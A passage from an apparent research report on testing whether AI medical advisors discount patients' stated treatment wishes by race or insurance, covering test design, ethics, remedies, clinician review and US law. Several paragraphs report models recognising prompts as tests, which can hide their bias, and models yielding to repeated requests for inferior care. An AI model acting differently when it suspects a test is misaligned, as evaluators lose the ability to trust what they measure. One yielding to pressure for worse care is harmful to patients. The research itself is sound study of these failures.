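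Explicit wording can also make models favour a group rather than treat it neutrally. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared eleven models with human respondents and found that models trained to follow instructions often favoured the marginalised groups that people judged more harshly. The paper suggests that words such as "trans" trigger a favourable answer. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found a similar effect in six open models, which used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or resembled a test.

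Realistic details can reveal a bias that a simple test misses, and the bias can run in the opposite direction from the prejudice a researcher expects. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested four open models on hiring prompts with instructions to avoid bias. The models showed differences of less than 2% with simple prompts. When the prompts included real details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 15% in some combinations, in favour of Black and female candidates.

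The crossed design makes the comparison harder for a model to notice, because each prompt contains only one patient and not the matched version. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to say in their own words what a single application was for, none of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. When they offered a list of purposes that included a fairness test, between 10% and 96% of the answers chose it, depending on the model. The list made the question leading, because models also chose the fairness test for 74% of the disguised comparisons that contained no racial contrast. Researchers should therefore ask an open question first. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for measuring how easily models can identify a given set of prompts as a test.

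A realistic patient record makes the test harder for the model to recognise. The record can list the payer in its usual place among the address, allergies and medications, where it does not stand out. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that internal signals which researchers had read as awareness of a test mostly tracked the rigid format of benchmark questions, which is a reason to use ordinary clinical prose. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. A realistic record may therefore help little if the prompt ends by asking for an aggressiveness score from 1 to 5, which no patient would request.

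Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions about bias, which is a drawback of using indirect cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that two open models almost never refused requests written in dialect but were more cautious when users stated their identity outright.

A researcher can check how recognizing a test affects the model's answers by rerunning some of the cases with the announcement that Betley and colleagues used. If the discount shrinks when the prompt announces a test, the unannounced version is the better guide to ordinary use, though it may still understate the discount if the model sometimes guessed what the cases were for.

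## Telling an unjust discount from a justified difference

An AI advisor might have a good reason for giving some patients' wishes less weight, even if a well-run test finds that neither chance nor the scoring scale explains the difference. The hardest case to judge is an uninsured patient who asks for an expensive drug and gets advice to take a cheaper one.

Imagine two men with type 2 diabetes, one insured and one uninsured, who both need a second drug. Each says, "I want the one that's least likely to make my blood sugar drop too low." A newer drug is less likely to do that than an older one but costs far more. The advisor recommends the newer drug to the insured man and the older one to the uninsured man. A test would count this as discounting the uninsured man's preference. But if he can't pay for the newer drug, a prescription for it could leave him with no second drug.

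### What a patient can get and how much the wish counts

The advisor may have given both men's wishes the same weight and reached different advice only because one of them can't afford the drug. A simple formula separates the two explanations:

value of a drug = medical benefit + (weight of the wish × fit with the wish) − burden of paying

An unjust discount gives a patient's preference less weight because of who stated it, whereas a difference in what patients can afford changes only how hard it is for them to pay. In an invented example, a newer drug scores 5 for medical benefit and 3 for fit, while an older drug scores 6 for medical benefit and 0 for fit, and costs almost nothing.

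| Patient | Weight of the wish | Burden of paying for the newer drug | Value of newer drug | Value of older drug | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | Newer |
| Uninsured, equal weight | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Older |
| Uninsured, lower weight | 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 | 6 | Older |
| Uninsured, equal weight, someone else pays | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | Newer |
| Uninsured, lower weight, someone else pays | 0.2 | 0 | 5.6 | 6 | Older |

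The uninsured man gets the same advice whether or not the advisor discounts his wish, unless someone else pays.

Doctors make similar adjustments. Bernheim, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *Influence of Patients' Socioeconomic Status on Clinical Management Decisions*, interviewed 18 primary care physicians in Connecticut, and all described changing care because of a patient's social or economic position. One insisted that chief executives and poor patients "get the exact same approach and treatment", then described changing prescriptions and ordering fewer tests for a poorer patient. The physicians chose cheaper drugs, postponed tests and tried to do more in one visit, and they believed that most of these changes helped. But one gave oxygen to a patient with suspected sleep apnoea who couldn't afford a sleep study, and worried that this was "not the right treatment". Another thought that well-insured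 patients with pneumonia got unnecessary drugs, and that uninsured patients did just as well on penicillin.

These are the physicians' own accounts of their motives, and the study did not examine whether the patients had asked for something else. Some physicians also described poorer patients as distrustful or noncompliant, so a judgement about what a patient can manage may include a stereotype. Several spent extra time finding free medication, which suggests that what a patient can get depends partly on how hard someone looks. An AI advisor could tell the uninsured man which drug fits his wish, what it costs and where he might find help paying, and offer the older drug as a fallback. That would give his wish full weight even if he ended up taking the older drug. If the advisor recommends only the older drug, he doesn't get to decide whether the newer one is worth the price.

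### Telling the model that someone else will pay

To find out how much of a discount comes from cost, a researcher can repeat the whole test with a sentence added for every payer group: "A hospital fund will pay the full cost of any treatment, including tests and follow-up visits." The original versions need a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one about the hospital sending a written summary. The repeated test also needs all three preference conditions, because free treatment may change the default recommendation.

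If the discount is 0.6 points when nobody mentions the fund and 0.2 points when the fund pays, cost accounts for 0.4 points, or two-thirds of the discount, and something else accounts for the rest. Comparing two discounts takes more data than measuring one. In the earlier calculation, 56 matched cases were enough to detect a discount of 0.3 points. Detecting a 0.3-point difference between the discounts with and without the fund takes about 112 cases, if the two vary independently from case to case.

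If the discount disappears, it was based on what the patient could afford, or what the model assumed the patient could afford. Medicaid patients usually pay little or nothing for treatment the programme covers, so an advisor that treats them as unable to afford it is making a mistake. A researcher can check for this mistake by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what each patient would have to pay and comparing its answer with the coverage rules.

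If the discount persists, the model may have missed the sentence about the fund, which the researcher can check by asking it who pays. The discount may also reflect assumptions about other practical obstacles, such as unpaid time off work or having nobody at home to help after an operation. The researcher can remove these too, by adding that the patient has paid sick leave, a car and a sister who can stay for a month. If the model still gives the wish less weight, practical obstacles are probably not the reason.

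Cost is a poor explanation for some discounts, even before anyone runs this arm. The Medicaid patient described at the start asked for fewer side effects, but the advisor still recommended the full course of chemotherapy. A shortened course rarely costs more than a full one. Concern about cost could explain why an advisor resists a request for expensive treatment, but not why it recommends more treatment than a patient wants.

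The fund can also help explain a discount by race. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same insurance, and the model gives the Black patient's wish less weight than the white patient's unless the fund pays. The model has probably inferred from the Black patient's race that she is poor, although the record contains no evidence of that.

### When equal advice harms the patient

An advisor that ignored patients' finances would pass a test for discounts but could still harm patients who can't afford to follow its advice. Medical researchers call it a contextual error when a doctor's plan overlooks circumstances such as money, transport or caring for a relative. Between 2007 and 2009, researchers measured how often this happened by sending actors unannounced to 111 American internists. The physicians made error-free plans in 73% of uncomplicated visits, but in only 22% of visits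 where the patient's circumstances should have changed the plan.

AI advisors can make the same mistake while sounding sympathetic. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) includes a sample exchange in which an uninsured person with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes asks how to afford insulin. The reply reassures them and mentions that "there are programs out there", but doesn't name a programme or a price. Advice that is safe for one person may be unsafe for another. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kempermann and colleagues in which evaluators lowered their safety rating of the same advice from 5 to 3 out of 7 once they considered that the user was highly vulnerable.

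But an advisor can also yield too easily when someone mentions practical difficulties. Mishra and colleagues simulated caregivers who kept asking for inferior care, and had some of them stress whether care was manageable. By the fifth turn, GPT-5.6 Sol had switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice in 65.2% of these cases, compared with 33.9% when caregivers didn't stress this. A good advisor would look for a manageable way to provide the care the patient needs before settling for something worse.

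### Wishes shaped by hardship

Another defence of a discount is that poverty can change what people want. Suppose a man who has been uninsured for ten years says he doesn't need his knee replaced because he can live with the pain. He may have stopped wanting the operation because he could never have it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes the typical case as people scaling back their desires to match what is probable or at least possible.

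Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defends a version of this view, on which they are not autonomous because people adapt unconsciously and so can't examine what is shaping their wishes. Martha Nussbaum, who discusses the problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), and Amartya Sen are more concerned about justice. People who have long had very little may say they are content with it, so their contentment is poor evidence that others are treating them fairly. On this view, if an advisor simply accepts what the man says about his knee, he could miss out on the operation because of his years without insurance, even after he becomes able to get it.

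One could object that overriding his wish would be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an action as paternalism when its only justification is that it makes a person better off, and the person would prefer not to be treated that way. Recommending surgery to the man for his own good, against his stated wish, seems to fit. Serene Khader, another philosopher who has written about adaptive preferences, argues that people in bad circumstances often choose sensibly among poor options, and favours working with them to improve those options rather than treating them as unable to choose.

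An identity cue is weak evidence that a preference is adaptive. An advisor told only that a patient is uninsured can't tell whether he lost his coverage last month or never had any. Wealthy people and people who have been ill for years also adapt their wishes to their circumstances, so an advisor that raises this doubt only about poor patients is applying the theory of adaptive preferences selectively. The theory also mainly concerns people who ask for too little. If a poor woman asks for another course of chemotherapy, the possibility that poverty has lowered her expectations is no reason to discount her request.

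An advisor can take the concern seriously without giving anyone's wish less weight. It could ask the man, "If the operation were free and you had help at home, would you still rather not have it?" If he says no, the advice should change, and if he says yes, his wish should count as much as anyone else's. An advisor that discounts his wish would give his answer less weight whatever he said.

Researchers can test this explanation by having every patient add, "I'd feel the same if it were free." If the discount disappears, the advisor was probably unsure whether the patient's circumstances had shaped the wish. If it persists, someone who agrees with Elster could argue that unconscious adaptation shaped the added statement too. That may be true of some patients, but then nothing they said could remove the doubt, and an advisor that acted on that doubt would in effect be deciding for them.

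### What group statistics add to a clear statement

Statistics about a group can help an advisor interpret a vague remark. A patient who says "I'd rather keep things simple" could want fewer side effects, fewer appointments or a smaller bill. If uninsured patients more often mean the bill, an advisor that considers whether she is insured isn't necessarily prejudiced, though it would do better to ask her what she means.

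Group statistics matter much less once the patient has spoken clearly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50% of privately insured patients with a certain cancer prefer comfort to extra time, compared with 30% of patients on Medicaid. Let L be how many times more likely patients are to make a given statement if they prefer comfort than if they don't. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × L

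| What the advisor has heard | Chance that the privately insured patient prefers comfort | Chance that the Medicaid patient prefers comfort | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 points |
| A vague remark (L = 2) | 66.7% | 46.2% | 20.5 points |
| A clear statement (L = 50) | 98.0% | 95.5% | 2.5 points |

The clear statement nearly closes the gap between the patients, which the vague remark leaves almost unchanged. It also raises the Medicaid patient's figure by 65.5 points and the other patient's by only 48, because it is more surprising coming from her. If each patient instead clearly asked for more time, the chance that they preferred comfort would fall to 2.0% for the privately insured patient and 0.8% for the Medicaid patient. Switching between the two clear statements therefore changes that chance by about 96 points for the privately insured patient and 95 for the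 Medicaid patient. An advisor that used the statistics correctly would respond almost equally to both patients. Group statistics could not justify the relative weight of 0.625 in the invented test result if the patients had stated their wishes clearly.

Researchers can also identify the cause of a discount by comparing vague and clear versions of the same wish. If the discount shrinks as the wording gets clearer, the advisor may be using group data to interpret the patient's wish. A discount that stays the same has some other cause.

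Some philosophers argue that even accurate statistics can't justify certain conclusions about an individual. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Rima Basu discusses Spencer, a restaurant worker who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that the Black diner in his section will tip badly. Basu argues that Spencer wrongs the diner by believing this, even if he has reported the studies correctly, and points out that a racist society can produce evidence that supports racist beliefs. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu proposes that a belief needs stronger evidence when more is at stake morally, a position philosophers call moral encroachment.

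Bolinger (2018) makes a related argument in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*. The night before John Hope Franklin received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club, where he had been the first Black member. A woman handed him her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all of the club's attendants were Black, so she had good statistical evidence that he was one. Bolinger argues that she still shouldn't have taken for granted that he was an attendant, because accepting a claim means dismissing the possibility of error, and her evidence didn't justify that given the wrong she would do him if she was mistaken.

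By Bolinger's test, an advisor can't take a belief for granted if being certain of it would change what it is best to do. Suppose an advisor thinks it 80% likely that an uninsured patient is refusing an operation because of worry about the bill. If it were certain, it could go straight to explaining how to get financial help. Since it is only 80% sure, it should first ask the patient whether the bill is the reason.

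Bolinger also describes a case in which a bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong to hold that company liable on the statistic alone. But if two companies each owned half the buses, it would seem acceptable to hold one liable because a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was that company's color. Testimony can support a conclusion that a stronger statistic can't. This applies to stated preferences because a patient describing her own wishes is also a witness, and usually the best one available.

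In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner opposes moral encroachment, arguing that only evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. The disagreement matters less for an AI advisor, because the advisor also acts on its beliefs. Someone who thinks a statistical belief about a patient is justified can still object when the advisor uses it to overrule the patient.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested how well GPT-4 could predict which of two treatments each of 50 synthetic patients would choose. The researchers based these patients on answers from real people with a history of cancer, and the treatments differed in expected survival, out-of-pocket cost and other attributes. Such predictions might help the family of an unconscious patient, but they would be a poor reason to doubt a conscious patient's stated preference.

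*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that even for unconscious patients, nobody needs a predictor trained on a person's messages and other digital traces if those traces clearly record what the person wanted. If they don't, the predictor has little evidence to use. By the first part of this argument, an advisor doesn't need to predict what a patient wants when she has just told it.

### Changing race and nothing else

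The test changes a patient's race and leaves everything else the same, an idea borrowed from discrimination law. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race", with everything else unchanged. Some scholars would object that a researcher can't change a patient's race alone.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against understanding discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race while leaving the rest of their life the same. Race can't be isolated in this way because it partly consists of how a society treats people and what it expects of them. Calling an act discriminatory is also a moral judgment. Kohler-Hausmann therefore argues that a researcher needs an account of what race means in a society and a theory of what is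 fair there, as well as a measured effect.

Sen and Wasow (2016) offer a partial solution in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. They treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can vary, such as a name or a dialect. They propose measuring either the effect of exposing someone to a racial cue or the effect of one element that differs among people of the same race. The crossed test uses the first method.

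Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceiving someone's race is the same as discrimination. They argue that people's perception of race is often tied to how they see other facts relevant to a decision. For example, a doctor might interpret the same complaint of pain differently depending on who makes it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) still tries to explain discrimination in terms of cause and effect, by treating race as a summary of more specific features. Researchers who use this approach have to state which features they count as part of race, so that others can challenge the choice.

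These arguments limit what a test can show, but the test is still useful. A researcher can't change a patient's race, but can replace "white" with "Black" in a record and measure the effect. The result would support a claim such as "In these cases, the word 'Black' reduced the effect of the patient's preference by 0.6 points." Whether that reduction is unjust is a moral question. For race the answer is usually easy, because being Black is no reason for a woman's wish for comfort to count less. Insurance is harder to judge because it can affect what treatment she can get, so the test needs the version in which a fund pays.

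The objection weakens a finding of no difference more than a finding of a difference. A test that changes only the race label leaves the wording of the notes, the choice of hospital and the patient's history with doctors unchanged. Racism may have shaped all of these, so a model that responds the same way to the words "Black" and "white" may still treat real patients unequally.

### Reading the pattern of results

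Default advice can differ greatly between patients even when none of them has stated a preference, and the difference doesn't always favour the more privileged patient. In one case of panic attacks, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen included the experts' preferred diagnosis in its top three 98.3% of the time when the patient had little education and 30.8% of the time when the patient was highly educated.

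An advisor that ignores everyone's wishes equally would not be giving anyone's wishes less weight because of who they are, but it could still harm some groups more than others. Sanjay Basu's *The Value Sensitivity Gap* suggests that weak responsiveness to patients' preferences may matter most where patients have little power to overrule a recommendation.

Greater deference to poor or Black patients isn't necessarily good for them. When Mishra and colleagues tested requests for inferior care, 78.0% to 91.4% of the resulting failures, depending on the model, could have caused moderate or severe harm. An advisor that gave way more often to patients on Medicaid could expose them to more of that harm while appearing to respect them.

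| Result | Reading it supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the default advice differs | Identity changes the starting recommendation, but not the weight of a wish | Whether medical need or access to treatment justifies the gap |
| One group's wishes have less effect in both directions | A general discount, and the best evidence of injustice if it persists when the wish is clear and a fund pays | Whether clinicians think the model gives this group too little weight or the other group too much |
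| One group's wishes have less effect in one direction only | The model steers the group towards more or less treatment, or assumes it knows what the group wants | Cost, if the model resists only expensive requests; the default advice and the ends of the scale |
| The model ignores one group's statements more often | The model fails to treat these patients' words as a reason to change its advice, even if it acknowledges them | Whether the default already suited the patient, and whether the model ignores everyone equally often |
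| The marginalised group's wishes have more effect | Overcorrection, or a default that was further from what these patients wanted | Whether clinicians consider the resulting advice safe, and whether the model also gives way to harmful requests |

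## What could reduce a discount, and who would check

A developer or hospital that finds an unjust discount can change what the model reads, how it reasons, or what happens to its answer before anyone acts on it. The searches described earlier found no study that measured a discount, so the evidence for these remedies comes from research on unequal default advice and weak responsiveness to patients' wishes.

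### Removing identity from the record

Software can delete the payer, the patient's race and the patient's name before the model reads the record. Other details, such as a home address or a referral from a free clinic, may still reveal some of this information. Deleting the payer can also harm the patient. In the earlier diabetes example, if the record didn't show that the man was uninsured, the advisor would recommend the newer drug without warning him about the price.

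A hospital could keep the payer from influencing the model's ranking of treatments by asking the model twice. The first prompt would give the illness, the options and the patient's wish, but not the payer, and ask the model to rank the treatments by how well they suit the patient. The second would add the payer and ask what each treatment would cost the patient and where to get help paying, without changing the ranking. This approach is untested, and it works only if the hospital controls what the model reads, since a patient using a chatbot may mention her insurance herself.

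### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

Developers can instead leave the details in and tell the model to disregard them. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested this on two invented epilepsy cases. In one, the model had to name the likely diagnosis for a patient who had collapsed and shaken uncontrollably three times. In the other, it had to say whether to change the treatment for a patient on epilepsy medication who had had a seizure in the past year. Each case had a high-status version, about a male banker, and a low-status version, about a woman from Mexico or Panama in dirty clothes.

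Six models answered every version ten times, with and without an instruction to remove all irrelevant facts before considering the case, for a total of 480 responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the high-status patient, then for the low-status patient.

| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, with instruction |
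|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| Average | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

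On average, the instruction narrowed the gap from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. It worked very well for Gemini and GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet's diagnosis gap widened, and its treatment gap shrank partly because its advice to the banker got worse. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have counted the smaller treatment gap as a success.

The high-status and low-status patients also differed in sex and national origin, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap came from class. Sex may be relevant to the diagnosis, because seizures that resemble epilepsy but have a psychological cause are more common in women. The treatment case is closer to a test of credibility. Both patients say they take their medication as prescribed, and a model that gave the woman's statement less weight might have advised her to take the medication more reliably instead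 of changing it. Bhansali and colleagues did not examine why the answers differed.

Neither patient stated a preference. If a patient does, this kind of instruction could backfire, because the model has to decide which facts are irrelevant and might ignore the patient's wish as well as details like the banker's gold watch. In the urn game, telling models to treat a reporter's description as irrelevant made them ignore most reporters of every kind. Anyone who adds such an instruction should check that the advice still responds to what patients want, and whether it responds equally to different patients.

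### Making the model show how each option serves the wish

A developer could require the model to write down how well each treatment serves the patient's wish before recommending one. Basu tested six prompt changes, and the closest to this one had the model rate each treatment against several criteria. It helped little and added 5.6 seconds to each answer. Basu concludes that prompts alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that developers may have to change how they train models. To do that, they would need to decide how much each wish should change the advice. The scoring method that worked in the urn game can't determine this, but a panel of clinicians and patients could.

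Written ratings might still help a reviewer find the source of a discount. Suppose a model rates the gentler regimen 5 out of 5 for how well it fits each cancer patient's wishes, but recommends it only to the privately insured patient. If its other ratings are also the same for both patients, the model has correctly identified the Medicaid patient's wish but given it less weight.

A developer could also have a separate program do the weighing. The model would rate each treatment's medical benefit and its fit with the patient's wish, and the program would combine the ratings using a weight the patient chooses. The patient's identity could then affect the model's advice only through the ratings, which are easier to compare between patients than a paragraph of reasons.

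### Rerunning the case with a different patient

Software could also check each recommendation by replacing "Medicaid" with "private insurance", asking the model again and flagging any change in the answer. But models often give different answers to the same question, so a flagged change may not be due to the insurance type.

Suppose that, when patients ask for less treatment, a model recommends chemotherapy to 70% of those on Medicaid and 50% of those with private insurance. By the earlier formula, one run of each version would give different recommendations in 50% of cases. But if the model recommended chemotherapy to 70% of both groups, the two runs would still differ in 42% of cases. So flagging one patient's advice because the runs differ provides almost no evidence that the model discounted her wish.

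The direction of the disagreements is much more informative across many patients than for one. In 1,000 such cases, the unequal model would recommend chemotherapy only in the Medicaid version about 350 times and only in the private version about 150 times. The equal model would produce each result about 210 times. Rerunning cases therefore works better as a monthly audit than as a warning on a doctor's screen.

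The audit also has to distinguish a discount from a difference in the advice the model gives when no preference is stated. To do this, the software needs to run both versions again without the preference, making four prompts per case. If the gap in recommendations is larger with the preference than without it, the model is responding to the preference differently depending on who states it. Adding the sentence about a hospital fund to all four prompts would help rule out cost as the reason.

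### What a clinician can catch

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to review AI advice before it affects a patient. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the chest-pain trial mentioned earlier. Physicians in the trial watched a video of a white man or a Black woman and answered four questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4.

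With the advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The improvement was nearly identical, with no significant interaction (P = 0.88). Physicians were more accurate for the Black woman even before the advice, whereas an earlier study using the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on the video call, or that bias among physicians is inconsistent.

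The trial does not show whether clinicians would correct biased advice, because there was none to correct. For the first two questions, every physician read the same prepared answer, whichever patient they had seen. For the other two, they questioned GPT-4 themselves. The patient also expressed no preference about treatment. The results come from one case, with only 25 physicians per patient, but they show that physicians readily change their minds. Only 12% initially chose the correct first step, giving aspirin and sending the patient to the emergency department, and much of the improvement came on that question. If physicians follow unequal advice as readily as they followed good advice, their review won't remove a discount.

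Clinicians do overrule AI in other settings. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinician review. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not.

A discounted preference is harder to spot than a request the AI has declined. If a doctor asks about a Medicaid patient with advanced cancer and the advisor recommends more chemotherapy, the advice may look reasonable because the decision is close and either option would be. The doctor doesn't see what the advisor would have recommended for a privately insured patient with the same wish. Researchers could test whether showing doctors both recommendations helps by giving them advice that discounts a patient's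 wish and counting how many give the wish its full weight.

### Labels for the values in a model

A hospital choosing between AI advisors would also benefit from knowing how each treats patients' wishes. The symposium Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. According to Basu, the labels would distinguish allocative values, which concern how to distribute resources and how the developer makes money, from individual-care values, such as tolerance of risk and the importance of quality of life. The symposium concluded that no organisation has the combined expertise in AI, medicine and ethics to manage the labels, and that nobody had the measurements to fill them in.

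Basu offers the models' default scores as a first attempt at those measurements. GPT-5.2's default was 4 in the chest discomfort case and 3 in the cancer case, so a single score per model would be misleading. A label would also have to name the model version. When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department.

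A label that listed only default scores and average responsiveness would miss a discount. The invented results from the crossed test, including the version in which a fund pays, show what a fuller label could report:

| Entry on the label | Private insurance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Movement between asking for less and for more | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Relative weight of a stated preference | 1 | 0.63 |
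| Relative weight when a fund pays | 1 | 0.88 |

The advice moves 1.3 points on average across the two groups. A model whose advice moved 1.3 points for everyone would have the same average, so a hospital would need the separate columns to tell the two models apart. The label should also give a confidence interval for each relative weight, because a figure of 0.63 from a handful of cases could easily be due to chance.

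Federal policy is moving away from labels. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. In October 2026 the government finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement from 28 December. Nonalgorithmic reports that the official reasons included clinicians rarely opening the labels and compliance costs discouraging investment. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the labels' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software.

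Those staff would probably be the main readers of a values label too. A hospital can still require a label in its purchase contract and ask for new figures whenever the developer updates the model. But a small clinic may have too little bargaining power to insist, and may have no staff to check the figures.

### What US law covers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The protected grounds in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), an unofficial but regularly updated online copy of the current rule, are race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not income or insurance status. The rule could apply if an advisor gave a patient's wishes less weight because she was Black, but not if it did so only because she was on Medicaid. Some people qualify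 for Medicaid through a disability, which is protected, but the payer field doesn't identify them.

The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", defined broadly enough to include an AI advisor that a hospital uses for clinical decisions. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule's text, which bars organisations from discriminating through such tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. According to a letter from the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the rule does not prescribe how to identify the risk, so a hospital does not have to run anything like the crossed test. It is also unclear whether a name or a free-text note counts as an input that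 measures race.

These duties remain in force in late 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). In June 2026, HHS promised to keep enforcing the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability. How actively it will do so is uncertain. The American College of Radiology warned in 2025 that the department's reorganisation and the removal of online guidance made its intentions less clear.

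In July 2026, HHS narrowed what a hospital could be liable for under its regulations for Title VI, the 1964 law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. It ended liability for disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will now pursue only intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical differences as evidence of intent.

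The effect of the July change on Section 1557 is unsettled. The Section 1557 rule requires organisations to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which no longer include prohibitions based on effects. But the rule also has a general ban on discrimination, which those specific prohibitions do not limit. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, describes the change as limited to Title VI.

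The distinction between intent and effect matters for the discounts described earlier. Suppose a test changes only "white" to "Black" in a record, and the patient's wish then counts for less. The tool is treating patients differently by race, although the hospital may not have intended or known about it. A hospital that saw the result and kept using the tool would find it harder to deny intent. Suppose instead that the tool gives less weight to any wish a clinician records with "insists" or "claims", and that clinicians use those words more often for Black patients. The tool applies the same rule to everyone, so a complaint would have to rely mainly on the unequal effect, the kind of case HHS has stopped pursuing under Title VI.

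Patients who consult a chatbot on their own probably have less protection still. The rule on decision support tools applies only when an organisation covered by Section 1557 uses the tool. If a patient asks ChatGPT about chemotherapy at home, the rule requires no one to check whether the chatbot discounts her preferences, unless the chatbot's developer receives federal health funding.
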